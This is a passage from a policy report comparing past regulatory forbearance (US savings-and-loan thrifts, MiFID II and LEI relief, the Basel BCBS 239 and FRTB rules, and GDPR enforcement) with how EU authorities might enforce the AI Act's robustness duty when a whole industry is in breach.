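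Two other economists, Benston and Carhill, concluded that forbearance between 1985 and 1989 had benefited taxpayers because many troubled thrifts avoided excessive risks. Kane and Yu used the same data source and disagreed. They argued that the government had in effect invested in the insolvent thrifts by backing their debts, but that private owners took most of the gains when a thrift recovered. Once they included a charge for that investment, forbearance was costly overall. Even so, delays of a year or less produced gains about as often as losses, before counting the damage to other firms.

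Forbearance also affected the wider economy. *Does Going Easy on Distressed Banks Help the Macroeconomy?* compares US states with more and less forbearance. The more lenient states had more lending and property activity at first, but larger falls in credit and output after forbearance ended in 1989. The study estimates that a stricter policy could have avoided the recession of 1990–91, but that is a large conclusion to draw from differences between states.

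Leniency did less damage at another group of savings banks insured by the FDIC. The FDIC also gave some of these banks time to recover, but it restricted their growth and had enough money to close those that were failing. The FDIC is not neutral about its own record, but the national commission also credited its growth limits and its more sparing use of accounting devices.

Ending forbearance also caused trouble. In 1989 Congress stopped thrifts from counting most of this goodwill as capital, which left many of them short of capital. The Supreme Court ruled in 1996 that the government had broken its contracts, and by July 2000, 141 firms that had acquired thrifts had sued. One won $909 million, but an appeals court set that judgment aside the next year (FindLaw, *The Continuing Cost of the S&L Crisis*, 2001).

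### When closing one firm could spread panic

Forbearance can be justified if closing one bank would bring down sound ones. *Reputational Contagion and Optimal Regulatory Forbearance* (Morrison and White, 2013) shows how this could happen even if the banks have no dealings with each other. Depositors cannot judge a bank for themselves, so they rely on the regulator to keep out bad ones. When the regulator closes a bank, depositors learn that it made a mistake, and they may withdraw their money from other banks it approved. Keeping the weak bank open wastes resources, but it can save sound banks that are worth more.

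The argument holds only for regulators of middling reputation. A highly trusted regulator can close a bank without starting a panic, while a very poor one lets in so many bad banks that the system is not worth protecting. The leniency also has to be secret. Morrison and White point out that depositors ran on the British bank Northern Rock when the Bank of England announced emergency funding for it, but did not run on HBOS and RBS, which received secret support. Three banks are weak evidence, and secrecy has a drawback, since people who expect hidden rescues are less willing to deposit money.

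*Should Bank Supervisors in Developing Countries Exercise More or Less Forbearance?* also accepts that occasional forbearance can help where regulation is sophisticated. But it argues that regulators in developing countries should have less freedom to use it, because they tend to have worse information and weaker incentives to serve the public.

An AI authority would find it hard to keep such leniency secret, because outside researchers can test many products and publish the results. If the authority withdrew one hiring tool, customers might well lose faith in others, but unlike bank depositors, they would have no money to pull out before everyone else did.

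### Staff, courts, politics and competition

Regulators also go easy for reasons other than protecting customers. Martynova, Perotti and Suarez (2022) list several from the research on banks: supervisors may want to hide their own mistakes, lack the capacity to act, or worry about their jobs or the next election. Most of these can also lead regulators to go easy on a single firm, but they become stronger when a whole industry is in breach, because the same staff must handle more cases and the firms can lobby together.

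The Bank Board had far too few staff. It generally had only five enforcement lawyers, or one for every 83 thrifts that were insolvent at the end of 1982. In 1984 it paid its examiners an average of $24,775, while the three federal banking agencies paid between $30,764 and $37,900, and thrifts regularly hired away its experienced staff.

With so few lawyers, the Board avoided cases that a thrift might contest. The FDIC reports that the Board settled for weaker terms, pursued only the strongest cases and, because there were few precedents, generally avoided accusing thrifts of "unsafe and unsound" practices. As a result, few new precedents were set. The first authority to enforce the AI Act's "appropriate level" of robustness will also lack precedents.

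The Board also depended on the industry for information. Thrifts owned the regional banks that supervised them, and their financial reports were often outdated and unreliable. Curry and Shibut partly blame those reports for early forecasts that were far too low. The Bush administration first expected just over 400 failures in the clean-up that began in 1989, and within a year raised that to 700 or 800. Poor information made the cost of waiting look lower than it was, though this does not prove that it caused the leniency.

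Political pressure is better documented. In the early 1980s the Treasury and the White House budget office urged the Board to use forms of forbearance that would not immediately add to the federal deficit. When the Board tried to crack down in 1984, the industry, the administration and key members of Congress all resisted. Politics mattered in other countries too. Across the 21 countries Brown and Dinç studied, governments were less likely to take over or close a failing bank in the second half of the electoral cycle.

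Competition between jurisdictions weakened the rules further. Thrifts could choose a state or a federal charter, and many of California's largest switched to federal ones. Between 1980 and 1982, the assets of California's state-chartered thrifts fell from $82 billion to less than $30 billion, and the state's supervisory department lost funding in proportion. California responded with a law that let its thrifts invest without limit in real estate from January 1983. The department had 44 staff that year, down from 178 in 1978.

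### Why closing a bank is a poor model for a technical duty

Most of this research concerns takeover and closure, which are among the harshest measures a regulator can take against a firm. Brown and Dinç warn that their findings may not extend to milder measures, for which they had no reliable data. A market surveillance authority can fine a company or order it to fix a fault without putting it out of business.

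That changes the result of the ten-firm example. Suppose each firm can repair its product for €20 million without interrupting the service. Ordering all ten to do so costs €200 million and prevents €1 billion of harm, so the regulator should act even though the whole industry is in breach.

If no repair exists, an order to fix the product is in effect an order to withdraw it. A bank can fix a capital shortage by raising money, but an AI provider may need a defence that nobody has invented. Fines would help only if they pushed firms to fund research or leave the market.

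Withdrawing every product may cost less than closing every bank. An employer that loses its CV-sorting tool can go back to reading CVs, so it loses only the tool's advantage over reading them. If the old method provides 95% of the tool's value, withdrawing all ten products in the example costs customers €500 million and prevents €1 billion of harm. The loss would be much larger for a medical system that does something doctors cannot.

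Delay would also harm different people under the AI Act than it did in the thrift crisis. Insolvent thrifts ran up losses that the government had insured, and taxpayers eventually paid for them. A hiring tool that is easy to manipulate harms the honest applicants it wrongly ranks lower, and most of them will never find out.

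## What happened when markets were not ready for MiFID II?

MiFID II, which the EU adopted in 2014, moved more trading onto regulated platforms, extended price transparency from shares to bonds and derivatives, and strengthened investor protection. It also required about 300 trading venues to supply data on some 15 million financial instruments, according to a Commission press release carried by Mondo Visione.

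The legislators expected MiFID II to be hard to implement, so they allowed 30 months for preparation instead of the usual 18 to 24, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). But ESMA, the national regulators and the trading venues had to build most of the new data system from scratch, and they could not design it properly without the final technical rules. In *Implementation timeline for MIFID/MiFIR* (2015), ESMA's chair, Steven Maijoor, warned the Commission that those rules would probably come into force only a few months before the January 2017 start.

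The regulators were also behind with their own work. Markets Media reported in November 2015 that ESMA had agreed to run a central data hub for 27 of the 28 member states, at a cost of about €6 million, but that some of those states had only recently joined. Maijoor had sent his letter on 2 October and at first kept it private to avoid "confusion and speculation". ESMA released the accompanying note in November, and JWG quoted its statement that the project was "already past the point of no return".

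A delay was still not certain, because in 2013 the Commission had refused ESMA's request to delay EMIR reporting, as Markets Media noted. This time the European Parliament would accept a year's delay, but only if the Commission finished the implementing rules without falling further behind. It also wanted a roadmap for the IT systems, according to CMS's *Expected one year delay to the implementation of MiFID II and MiFIR*. Parliament made both demands of EU institutions and did not require firms to promise anything. On 10 February 2016 the Commission proposed a new date of 3 January 2018, which the legislature accepted.

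### Why the whole package waited

The Commission considered delaying only the parts of the law that needed the missing data, but those parts were extensive. Firms could not be sure which trades to report without a common list of instruments. ESMA needed trading data to work out which bonds were liquid, and the transparency rules depended on that. A regulator also can hardly enforce a limit on how many wheat contracts a trader holds if nobody reports the holdings.

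The Commission acknowledged that most of the investor protection rules did not depend on the data, but it delayed them too. It argued that firms would pay more to adapt their systems in stages, that the line between the two sets of rules would be hard to draw, and that temporary rules would take staff away from building the permanent system. Its one good example of the overlap was the requirement that firms seek the best result when they carry out a client's order. It is an investor protection rule, but the related disclosures depend on liquidity data.

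These arguments are convincing for the market rules and weaker for the rest. Firms could largely have followed the rules on selling financial products by the original deadline, but investors had to wait another year for them. The Commission produced no separate impact assessment for the delay, reasoning that the substance of the law had not changed, so it did not estimate the cost to investors.

The proposal explained the length of the delay with ESMA's timetable. ESMA had divided the work into five steps, from requirements and specifications through development and testing to deployment, and expected to finish by January 2018 if the technical rules were settled by mid-2016. The proposal kept 3 July 2016 as the deadline for writing the directive into national law, despite lobbying by member states, according to Covington's *European Commission Confirms One Year Delay for Entire MiFID II Package*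 (2016). Some governments were slower than the firms. At the end of June 2018, almost six months after the new start date, Spain, Sweden and three other countries had not fully written the directive into national law, according to JD Supra's *AIFMD*.

MiFID II took effect on the new date, whereas the EU has moved the dates of some Basel bank rules more than once. ESMA's *Annual Report 2018* (2019) describes a much smoother start than many had predicted. However, ESMA was judging its own project, and it had needed to grant a second, smaller relief two weeks before the start.

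### Six more months for a missing code

The second relief concerned the legal entity identifier, or LEI, a 20-character code that identifies a company, fund or other legal entity. MiFIR, the regulation that accompanies the MiFID II directive, requires investment firms to include the LEIs of clients that are legal entities when they report trades. Supervisors use the codes to follow one company's trading across many brokers and countries. Such a client could not trade without an LEI, a rule the industry calls "no LEI, no trade".

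In December 2017 it became clear that some clients would not have codes in time. On 20 December ESMA (2017) announced a temporary six-month arrangement, which the national regulators supported. ICMA's *ESMA statement to support the smooth introduction of the LEI requirements* (2017), a briefing by a trade association for the bond market, describes how it worked. Regulators' systems would normally reject a trade report if the client's code was missing or was issued after the trade. During the six months, a firm could trade for a client without a code if it first collected the documents needed to apply for one on the client's behalf. It then had to apply immediately and send the report once the code arrived.

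Suppose a small manufacturer asked its bank to sell some bonds on 10 January. If the bank had the documents needed to apply for the manufacturer's code, it could sell the bonds that day, then apply and report the sale a week later. The supervisor would get the same information, only late. If the manufacturer refused to provide the documents, the bank would have to turn it away.

Trading venues got separate relief. They also had to give the code of each company whose shares or bonds they traded, but for six months they could substitute their own code for a non-EU company that had none. ESMA allowed no such substitution for EU companies, and a missing code counted as a breach by the venue from the first day.

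The FCA, the UK's financial regulator, could not change its automatic check by 3 January to allow for the relief, so it told firms to hold back the affected reports until it had. It expected trades with missing codes to be a very small fraction of total volume. Most of the market could already comply, which made this a much milder problem than the one in 2015.

### The rush for codes

GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2018) shows how quickly the number of codes grew. GLEIF is the foundation that oversees the organisations issuing them.

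| End of | Codes worldwide |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | 503,000 |
| September 2017 | 566,000 |
| December 2017 | 953,000 |
| March 2018 | 1,123,000 |

Between September and March the total number of codes rose by 557,000, and about 70% of that growth came before the rule applied. ESMA announced the relief only 11 days before the end of December, so it cannot explain much of the rush. The approaching deadline and the prospect of being shut out of the market explain it better. The FSB's *Thematic Review on Implementation of the Legal Entity Identifier* (2019) likewise found that entities mostly obtained codes where regulators required them.

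The earlier postponement seems to have done little to make clients get their codes sooner. MiFID II was originally due to apply from January 2017. In the first three months of that year the issuers gave out about 6,300 codes a month, hardly more than the 2016 average of 5,600 that an ESMA official cites in Markets Media's *ESMA's Verena Ross* (2018). In the three months before the new date they gave out more than 100,000 a month. Clients thus left most of the extra year unused. A code costs money every year, so a company that does not yet need one has little reason to apply early, whether or not it expects further relief.

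During the relief, the number of new codes worldwide fell from about 96,000 in January 2018 to 32,000 in March. These counts do not show what share of EU firms' clients had a code. The figures for securities measure coverage more directly. According to Markets Media's *ESMA Chair*, Maijoor said on 21 June 2018 that 95.5% of the instruments in ESMA's reference data had the correct code. The FSB estimated that by September issuers with codes accounted for more than 90% of the value of EU securities.

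### Why the relief ended on time

ESMA confirmed less than two weeks in advance that the temporary period for LEIs would end on 2 July 2018. *MiFID II temporary period for LEIs to end in July 2018* (ESMA, 2018) explains that nobody needed an extension because coverage had risen significantly among both issuers and clients.

The relief was also easy to end. The FSB found that by 2019 a first code cost $65 or less in almost every country, and a bank could apply on its client's behalf. If a few clients still had no code, firms could refuse their orders without disrupting the market. That made the threat to exclude them credible, just as a threat to close one bank is credible when nine others can keep operating.

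Much of the enforcement after 2 July was automated. The Swedish regulator Finansinspektionen's *Esma publishes new information regarding the LEI requirements under MiFIR* (2018) explains that, for trades after that date, the system again checked that the client's code had been issued by the time of the trade. ESMA said that national authorities would move from monitoring to supervisory action under a common plan. Its board had discussed the plan in May, including the staff it would require. ESMA's *Summary of Conclusions* (2018) records that the board wanted authorities to give priority to EU issuers, the companies for which venues had never had any relief.

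Many clients got a code so they could trade, then did not keep its details current. The code is permanent, but the holder is supposed to confirm its name, address and ownership every year. By January 2019, entities had renewed 76% of the German codes that were due and only 52% of the British ones, according to the FSB. Investment firms had no duty to make sure that their clients renewed.

### Data quality and penalties after 2018

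The data systems were running when MiFID II took effect, but the data were incomplete. One new rule capped "dark" trading, in which venues do not display orders before they are carried out, at 4% of the trading in a share on any one venue and 8% across the EU. ESMA could not publish its first calculations for the caps until March 2018 because the data it received had gaps and errors. It then reissued the previous results every month, partly so that authorities could lift suspensions triggered by incorrect reports.

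In July 2018 ESMA delayed some derivatives calculations even further, to February 2019, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *ESMA sets out plan for systematic internaliser regime calculations and publications* (2018). Banks needed the results to tell whether stricter rules applied to them. Of 340,000 bonds assessed that August, only 466 counted as liquid. In *The state of implementation of MIFID II and preparing for Brexit*, Maijoor (2018) expected better data to raise that number somewhat, but attributed most of the shortfall to deliberately cautious thresholds. ESMA thus kept to the legal start date by postponing some of the results the law was meant to produce.

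In the speech *Data and reporting*, Maijoor (2019) still saw "a long road ahead" to high-quality data and said that regulators lacked the resources to analyse the data they already had. The data has since improved, and ESMA can now calculate its transparency indicators from firms' transaction reports, according to its report for 2025, as summarised in A&O Shearman's *ESMA 2025 report on the quality and use of data*.

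The effect of penalties is less clear. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA report on sanctions and measures imposed under MiFID II in 2018* (2019) explains that ESMA must publish an annual report on the sanctions national authorities impose under MiFID II, starting with those of 2018. But ESMA's data quality reports first covered sanctions for reporting failures in the 2024 edition, according to Mondaq's *ESMA's data quality report*. Automatic checks and repeated corrections might have contributed more to the improvement than fines did.

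### Two kinds of relief for two kinds of problem

The 2016 postponement gave every firm an extra year, even those that did not need it, and firms that had prepared early gained nothing. The LEI relief was open only to firms that had collected their clients' documents, and each use of it led directly to an application for an LEI. The relief had a fixed end date rather than a target percentage, but ESMA could easily measure progress because an entity either has an LEI or does not.

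The LEI relief looks much better designed on that comparison, but it would not have solved the problem of 2015. A condition imposed on firms could not have made the regulators finish their hub or the Commission finish its technical rules, and firms could not test a connection to a system that did not exist. Parliament's demand for a roadmap made more sense for that kind of delay because it put pressure on the institutions that were late. The AI Act's missing harmonised standards are the same kind of delay.

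The LEI requirement also differed from the robustness duty in that everyone knew how to obtain a code, and a client that had one could meet the requirement for every later trade. An AI system can pass its provider's tests and fail a month later against an attack that nobody had tried before. An authority could still ask providers for a plan with dates, as the EU's banking authority later did for payment security, but it would need some way to check that the finished product was robust, which is much harder than checking a 20-character code.

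## What happened to the Basel rules that banks missed or resisted?

BCBS 239 is a standard on risk data from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks. Supervisors have found compliance with it much harder to judge than whether a client had an LEI, which a computer could check. The standard took effect for the world's largest banks in January 2016. Almost none of them complied, but the Committee left it in force.

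The EU instead postponed the Basel rules on capital for trading (the FRTB) twice, then adopted three years of relief for banks whose capital requirements the rules would raise.

### A data standard that almost no bank met

In the 2008 financial crisis, many banks had no clear idea how much they stood to lose. A bank might have lent to a company from London, bought its bonds in New York and sold it derivatives in Hong Kong, and recorded each deal on a different computer system. BCBS 239 requires a bank to be able to add up such exposures quickly and accurately. Eleven of its 14 principles apply to banks, and the other three apply to supervisors.

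The Committee published the principles in January 2013 and gave the largest banks three years to comply. Stacy Coleman, who represented the US Federal Reserve in the drafting group, had thought five years was more realistic, according to *Regulators bristle at slow progress on BCBS 239*, an article on the trade news site Risk.net. She recalled that supervisors "wanted to push hard on banks to fix things".

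In January 2015, 14 of 31 large banks said they would miss the deadline, Regulation Tomorrow reported, and the other 17 apparently expected to meet it. But when supervisors made the first assessment after the deadline, they found only one bank that fully complied, according to A-Team Insight, a financial technology publication. The 2015 figures came from the banks' assessments of themselves.

The next review found three compliant banks out of 30, and the 2022 assessment found two out of 31, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Basel Committee report on implementing principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023). Two banks that met the principles on complete data and on distributing risk reports in 2016 were "materially non-compliant" with them at the following review. In its press release on the 2022 results, the Basel Committee (2023) said that all the banks had more work to do to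 reach or maintain full compliance.

These counts can hide a lot of progress, because a bank has to satisfy every principle to count as fully compliant. If each bank had an 80% chance of a top grade on each of the 11 principles, independently of the others, its chance of a top grade on all of them would be 0.8¹¹, or about 9%, and about three banks in 31 would fully comply. If the chance on each principle rose to 90%, about ten would. Real grades are not independent, because the Committee treats good governance and IT systems as preconditions for the other principles, so a bank with poor IT will tend to fail several at once.

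### Why supervisors struggled to judge compliance

Supervisors grade banks' compliance with BCBS 239 from 1 (no serious effort) to 4 (full compliance), but the standard gives them no absolute criteria for the grades. Holger Harreis, a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, told Risk.net that the standard did not define its metrics concretely in advance. An executive at a Swiss bank said of the supervisors, "I don't think they have a clue."

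The Committee also acknowledged that supervisors' rising expectations explained some of the slow progress. When supervisors saw a bank adopt a better practice, they began to expect it of others. A bank could therefore improve its systems and still get the same grade or a lower one.

Article 15 of the AI Act could have the same effect, because it ties robustness to the state of the art. A hiring tool that was robust enough in 2028 might fall short in 2030 even if nobody changed it. A rising standard may be appropriate, since attackers improve too, but the number of compliant firms would then be a poor measure of progress.

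Supervisors found some tests that needed no agreed threshold. In "fire drills", they had a bank pull its data together and produce a report within a short time. They could also invent a scenario, ask the bank to calculate its exposure under it, and time the response. A bank can't pass such a test just by writing good policies. An AI authority could likewise attack a product without warning and see how quickly the provider noticed and responded.

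### How supervisors raised the pressure

By December 2015 the Basel Committee expected some banks to miss the deadline, but it did not move the date. Its *Third progress report on banks' adoption of risk data aggregation principles* (2015) instead recommended more thorough examinations and an independent evaluation of banks' compliance in early 2016. After the first assessment, the Committee recommended that banks draw up roadmaps. It estimated that banks would generally need five or six years from January 2013 to comply, which meant 2018 or 2019.

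In 2018 the Committee urged national supervisors to consider restricting banks' business or imposing capital add-ons, which are extra capital requirements for individual banks. It had to rely on those supervisors because its standards do not legally bind banks. Bankers told Risk.net that supervisors had threatened add-ons, but none could point to a case.

Some supervisors used other decisions to put pressure on banks. The Federal Reserve rejected Deutsche Bank's US capital plan that year, partly because of weaknesses in its data. The Swiss regulator Finma told one bank that new risk models affecting its capital would need an assessment against BCBS 239, so the bank had to improve its data to get the models it wanted. The Federal Reserve also sent banks notices of specific problems, but Ambreesh Khanna of Oracle, which sells software to banks, said banks were patching those problems without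 fixing the separate databases that caused them.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, had found in its own review that none of them fully complied. In May 2024 it published a more detailed guide to its expectations, including clear responsibility for risk data at board level. Progress remained slow. In its 2025 review, the ECB gave banks their best average overall score since 2016 but still found structural weaknesses in risk data, according to the consultancy iason (2026).

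If a bank does not fix a problem, the ECB can issue a binding decision with a deadline and then charge a penalty for each day of delay, as Mondaq's *ECB climate related enforcement* explains. The law firm A&L Goodbody reported that the ECB charged the Spanish bank ABANCA €187,650 in November 2025 and France's Crédit Agricole €7.55 million in February 2026. Both cases concerned climate risk. The ECB does not appear to have announced such a penalty over risk data.

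The climate cases still show how a supervisor can enforce a vague duty. It would have been hard to prove that either bank managed climate risk badly in general, so the ECB ordered each to complete a specific assessment by a set date. It could likewise order a bank to connect certain databases, and an AI authority could order a provider to test its product against a list of known attacks.

US regulators have fined at least one bank much more over data. In October 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined Citigroup's main bank $400 million for long-standing failures in risk management, data governance and internal controls. The problems were still not fixed in July 2024, when the OCC and the Federal Reserve fined Citigroup about $136 million more for making too little progress. The regulators were enforcing US law and their own orders to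 Citigroup, not BCBS 239. Nearly every large bank fell short of BCBS 239, but Citigroup's problems went well beyond it, so the fines were not clearly selective enforcement.

### A capital rule that the EU kept putting off

FRTB stands for Fundamental Review of the Trading Book. The trading book consists of the shares, bonds, derivatives and other assets that a bank holds to trade. The 2008 crisis showed that many banks had too little capital to cover losses on these assets.

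The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) describes the delays to the FRTB. The Basel Committee adopted the FRTB in 2016 and revised it in 2019. Its members agreed to apply it from January 2022, then postponed this to 2023 because of the pandemic. EU law set the date at January 2025, and the Commission postponed it to 2026 and then to 2027.

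The official reason was competition. By June 2024 Canada and Japan had applied the FRTB, but the US had not made clear when or how it would. Suppose a trade requires an American bank to hold €10 million of capital under US rules and a European bank to hold €13 million under EU rules. If both want to earn 10% on their capital, the European bank has to make €1.3 million a year from the trade and the American bank only €1 million, so the American bank can offer customers a better price.

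EU law allowed the Commission to postpone the rules for up to two years, and to amend them for up to three, if other countries departed significantly from the international standard. It did not require the Commission to show that banks couldn't comply. Banks generally could comply, because they can always use the FRTB's standardised approach, in which regulators set the formulas. A bank that wants to use its own models, which often produce a lower capital requirement, must pass demanding tests.

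When Maria Luís Albuquerque, the financial services commissioner, announced the second delay, she said that the EU "shall not participate in a race-to-the-bottom" (European Commission, *Commission proposes to postpone by one additional year*, 2025). But every jurisdiction that waits gives the others another reason to wait, and even those that have applied the rules may reconsider. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reports that the Canadian bank BMO and the Swiss bank UBS, which already operate under the FRTB, believe regulators could still follow softer US rules.

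The competition argument is weaker for the AI Act. A European bank has to meet EU capital rules on its trading in New York, but its American rivals there do not. The AI Act applies to anyone who sells a high-risk system in the EU, wherever they are based, so an American maker of hiring tools gains no advantage with European employers. A European maker could still face higher costs than its rivals when it sells abroad.

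### Relief in place of a third delay

The second postponement used up the Commission's two years, so in June 2026 it turned to its power to amend. Under this third act, the FRTB applies from 1 January 2027, but until the end of 2029 a bank whose capital requirement would rise can use a multiplier to cancel the increase. The EBA (2026) explains the calculation, which in simplified form is:

requirement = (amount under old rules ÷ amount under new rules) × amount under new rules

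If the old rules require €100 million and the new ones €125 million, the multiplier is 0.8, which brings the new requirement back down to €100 million. The bank recalculates the multiplier every quarter, so its requirement always equals the amount under the old rules.

To qualify for the relief, a bank must show from its figures for 31 March 2027 that the new rules would raise its requirement. It cannot join later, and it must keep running both calculations. But it does not have to make any progress towards holding the extra capital, whereas firms that used the LEI relief had to apply for a code each time. AFME (2026), a lobby group for banks and other financial firms, welcomed the multiplier.

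Parliament and the Council had three months to object to the act and could extend that period by another three, according to the European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*. An extended period would have ended in early December 2026. The Commission and EBA documents predate that deadline, so they do not show whether the act stands. In October, Risk.net was already treating the relief as granted.

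Other parts of the act suggest that competition was not the only problem. To use an internal model for a trading desk, a bank must pass a test that compares the model's results with the desk's profits and losses. The Commission acknowledged that several desks had struggled to pass, even where the model was not necessarily at fault. For three years, supervisors will therefore use the test only to monitor banks.

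The act also relaxes the rules on risk factors, the prices and rates that a model uses. It lowers the number of real prices a bank needs for a risk factor before the bank can model that factor normally. The Commission explained that outside companies had developed few data services to supply those prices, partly because major jurisdictions had delayed the FRTB and few banks had adopted the new models. The delays therefore contributed to the shortage of data services that the Commission cited as a reason for relief.

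### The no-action letters

Alongside the capital calculations, the FRTB includes stricter rules on which assets belong in the trading book and which in the banking book, where banks keep assets such as ordinary loans. Without a firm boundary, a bank could put each asset in whichever book required less capital.

Parts of these boundary rules began to apply in June 2023 and the rest in July 2024. Postponing the capital calculations did not suspend them, so a bank would have had to sort its assets by the new boundary while calculating its capital by the old one. The EBA issued its no-action letter of August 2024 to spare banks this, and had issued a similar one in 2023. In 2025 it confirmed that the 2024 letter would still apply after the second postponement.

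The third act created another conflict because the multiplier relies on the old boundary. The EBA's *Opinion of the European Banking Authority on the application of the provisions* (2026), a further no-action letter dated 3 August, advises supervisors not to enforce the new boundary until the end of 2029, or until the EU changes or applies the boundary rules. The letter takes effect only if the third act does. If it remains in effect until the end of 2029, some boundary rules will have gone unenforced for six and a half years.

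The letter also covers banks that do not use the multiplier. The EBA reasoned that holding them to a stricter boundary than their competitors would be unfair. Relief for banks that faced higher costs thus became a reason to relieve the rest, at least from the boundary rules. An AI authority that excused a few struggling providers from part of the robustness duty could face the same argument from the others.

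The EBA also asked the Commission to propose a change in the law, and the Commission intends to do so in early 2027.

### What happened to banks' efforts

Nobody seems to have compared what banks spent on the two standards, and the tasks were different, so the evidence on effort is indirect. BCBS 239 kept banks working after they missed the deadline, and the ECB found that several banks' programmes would run through 2019 or later. But banks also had their own reasons to improve their data. A managing director at a large auditing firm told Risk.net about a couple of cases where accurate data would have materially changed the assessment of whether a bank could survive a crisis.

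The work was slow, and some people in the industry blamed the lack of penalties. The Swiss executive who described Finma's demands said there "needs to be a penalty" if a bank makes decisions using figures it cannot rely on.

Banks still did some preparation despite the FRTB delays, because the EU had introduced the rules as a reporting requirement before making them binding. Low effort is clearest in internal models. *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) reported that the June relief had done little to encourage European banks to use them. The EBA has suspended its plan to collect data for comparing the new models until it is clear how many banks will adopt them.

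BMO and UBS chose the standardised approach even though the FRTB already applied to them, so delay is not the only explanation. The capital a bank would save may not justify the effort of passing the tests. But uncertainty about the final rules gives banks another reason to wait. In May 2026 the Commission was already planning permanent changes (Wilkes, 2026, *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*). In December dealers were still asking for a new parameter to recognise the benefits of diversification (Wilkes, 2026, *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*). A bank that builds a model for the current rules may have to rebuild it a few years later, so it can sensibly wait even if it has no wish to avoid the rules.

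## What do GDPR enforcement records show about industry-wide breaches?

European banks could put off work on the FRTB because it did not yet bind them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has bound almost every organisation that handles personal data since 25 May 2018. National data protection authorities have imposed billions of euros in fines under it. But when a whole industry was in breach, they often took years to act, and companies have so far paid little of the largest fines.

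### How much authorities have fined and collected

By January 2026, European authorities had imposed about €7.1 billion in GDPR fines, including €1.2 billion in the latest year, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026). Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) imposed €4.04 billion of the total. Many large American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, and the authority where a company is based usually leads cross-border GDPR cases.

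A few fines make up most of the money, so the totals mostly reflect how authorities treated a handful of very large companies. Figures in the *Annual Report 2025* of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the national authorities work together, show that Ireland and France imposed 88% of that year's total. Slovakia imposed the most fines, 542, but they averaged only about €865.

The total value of fines is also uncertain. *Numbers and Figures* (2026), by the law firm CMS, records only €6.11 billion up to March 2026. Much of the gap between this and DLA Piper's total may come from a €746 million fine on Amazon, which DLA Piper counts but which does not appear among CMS's ten largest. A Luxembourg court annulled that fine in March 2026.

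By April 2026, Ireland had collected only about €20 million, or 0.5%, of the fines it had imposed, according to *Fines*, the Data Protection Commission's public list of its penalties. One fine on Meta made up €17 million of that. Under Irish law, a fine becomes payable only when a court confirms it, and an appeal suspends collection. WhatsApp's €225 million fine from August 2021 was still under appeal. LinkedIn's challenge to a €310 million fine from 2024 had not moved past preliminary issues by October 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Supreme Court to hear appeal on preliminary issues arising in LinkedIn challenge* (2026).

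Fines can affect a company before it pays them. The Irish Times reported in *Meta's Irish arm sets aside €4bn to deal with data breach fines* (2026) that Meta's Irish arm has put aside €4 billion for data protection fines. Companies generally make such a provision when they think they will probably have to pay.

### What the 1.3% figure means

Only 1.3% of GDPR cases from 2018 to 2023 ended in a fine, according to *Data Protection Day* (2025) by the privacy campaign group noyb. noyb based the figure on data protection authorities' own statistics. The rate ranged from 0.03% in the Netherlands to 6.84% in Slovakia.

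A rough check gives a similar result. The European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) counts about 6,680 fines, 20,000 investigations that authorities opened on their own initiative, and 100,000 complaints a year. Over five and a half years that gives:

6,680 ÷ (550,000 + 20,000) ≈ 1.2%

noyb counts each complaint and each own-initiative investigation as a case. Some complaints are unfounded, and many concern the same company. If 1,000 people complain about one website and the authority fines it, the fine rate is 0.1%, even though the authority punished the only offender. The figure therefore does not measure a lawbreaker's chance of a fine. That chance could be higher than 1.3%, or lower, since many breaches never lead to a complaint.

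noyb contrasts the rate with the 3.7 million speeding tickets that Spain issued in 2022. But a speed camera records an offence, whereas an authority has to investigate whether a complaint describes one.

The time to a decision also depends on which cases one counts. Authorities took between 2 months (Spain) and 18 months (Romania) on average to close a complaint, according to EDPB (2023). Those averages leave out complaints that were still open, which probably include many of the hardest. About 86% of the more than 800 cases noyb had filed were still undecided in May 2023, and more than 58% had waited over 18 months, according to noyb's *5 Years of the GDPR* (2023). noyb's cases are not typical because it often takes on large companies, but they are closer to those that arise when a whole industry is in breach.

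The authorities reply that fines are only one of their tools. In 2022, authorities in 24 countries made about 6,700 decisions using their corrective powers, which include warnings, reprimands and orders as well as fines. Authorities across the EU had settled more than 20,000 complaints amicably by the time of the Commission's report. The Commission concluded that enforcement had led companies to take data protection seriously, though it based this partly on interviews with the authorities.

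The Amazon case is better evidence. In 2021 Luxembourg's authority, the CNPD, fined the company and ordered it to change how it used personal data for targeted advertising. The court annulled the fine because later EU case law required the authority to examine whether Amazon had been negligent. But CNPD (2026) reports that Amazon had complied with the order before the hearing. The order thus changed Amazon's conduct despite the annulment, though the prospect of a fine may have helped. The CNPD is now preparing a new decision, according to RTL Lëtzebuerg's *No Annulatioun vu 746 Milliounen Euro Strof* (2026).

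### Data transfers to the United States

The GDPR allows companies to send personal data abroad only if the data remain protected to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's. On 16 July 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield, an arrangement that more than 5,000 companies relied on to send data to the US. The court found that American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. A week later the European Data Protection Board confirmed that companies would get no grace period.

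Companies could still use standard contractual clauses, which are terms approved by the Commission, but only if these gave enough protection in practice. A contract between Meta's Irish and American companies does not bind the US government. Encryption can protect data that an American firm only stores, as long as the keys stay in Europe, but not data the firm has to read to run a social network. Some companies could keep their data in Europe, but for many services no contract or technical measure could make the transfers lawful.

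The first sanctions were mostly orders. In April 2021 Portugal's authority told the national statistics institute to stop sending census data to the US. noyb had filed 101 complaints in August 2020 about websites that used Google Analytics or a Facebook login tool. From late 2021 the Austrian, French and Italian authorities found that sites using Google Analytics had broken the law, but they did not fine them. Sweden fined the telecoms company Tele2 about €1 million in mid-2023.

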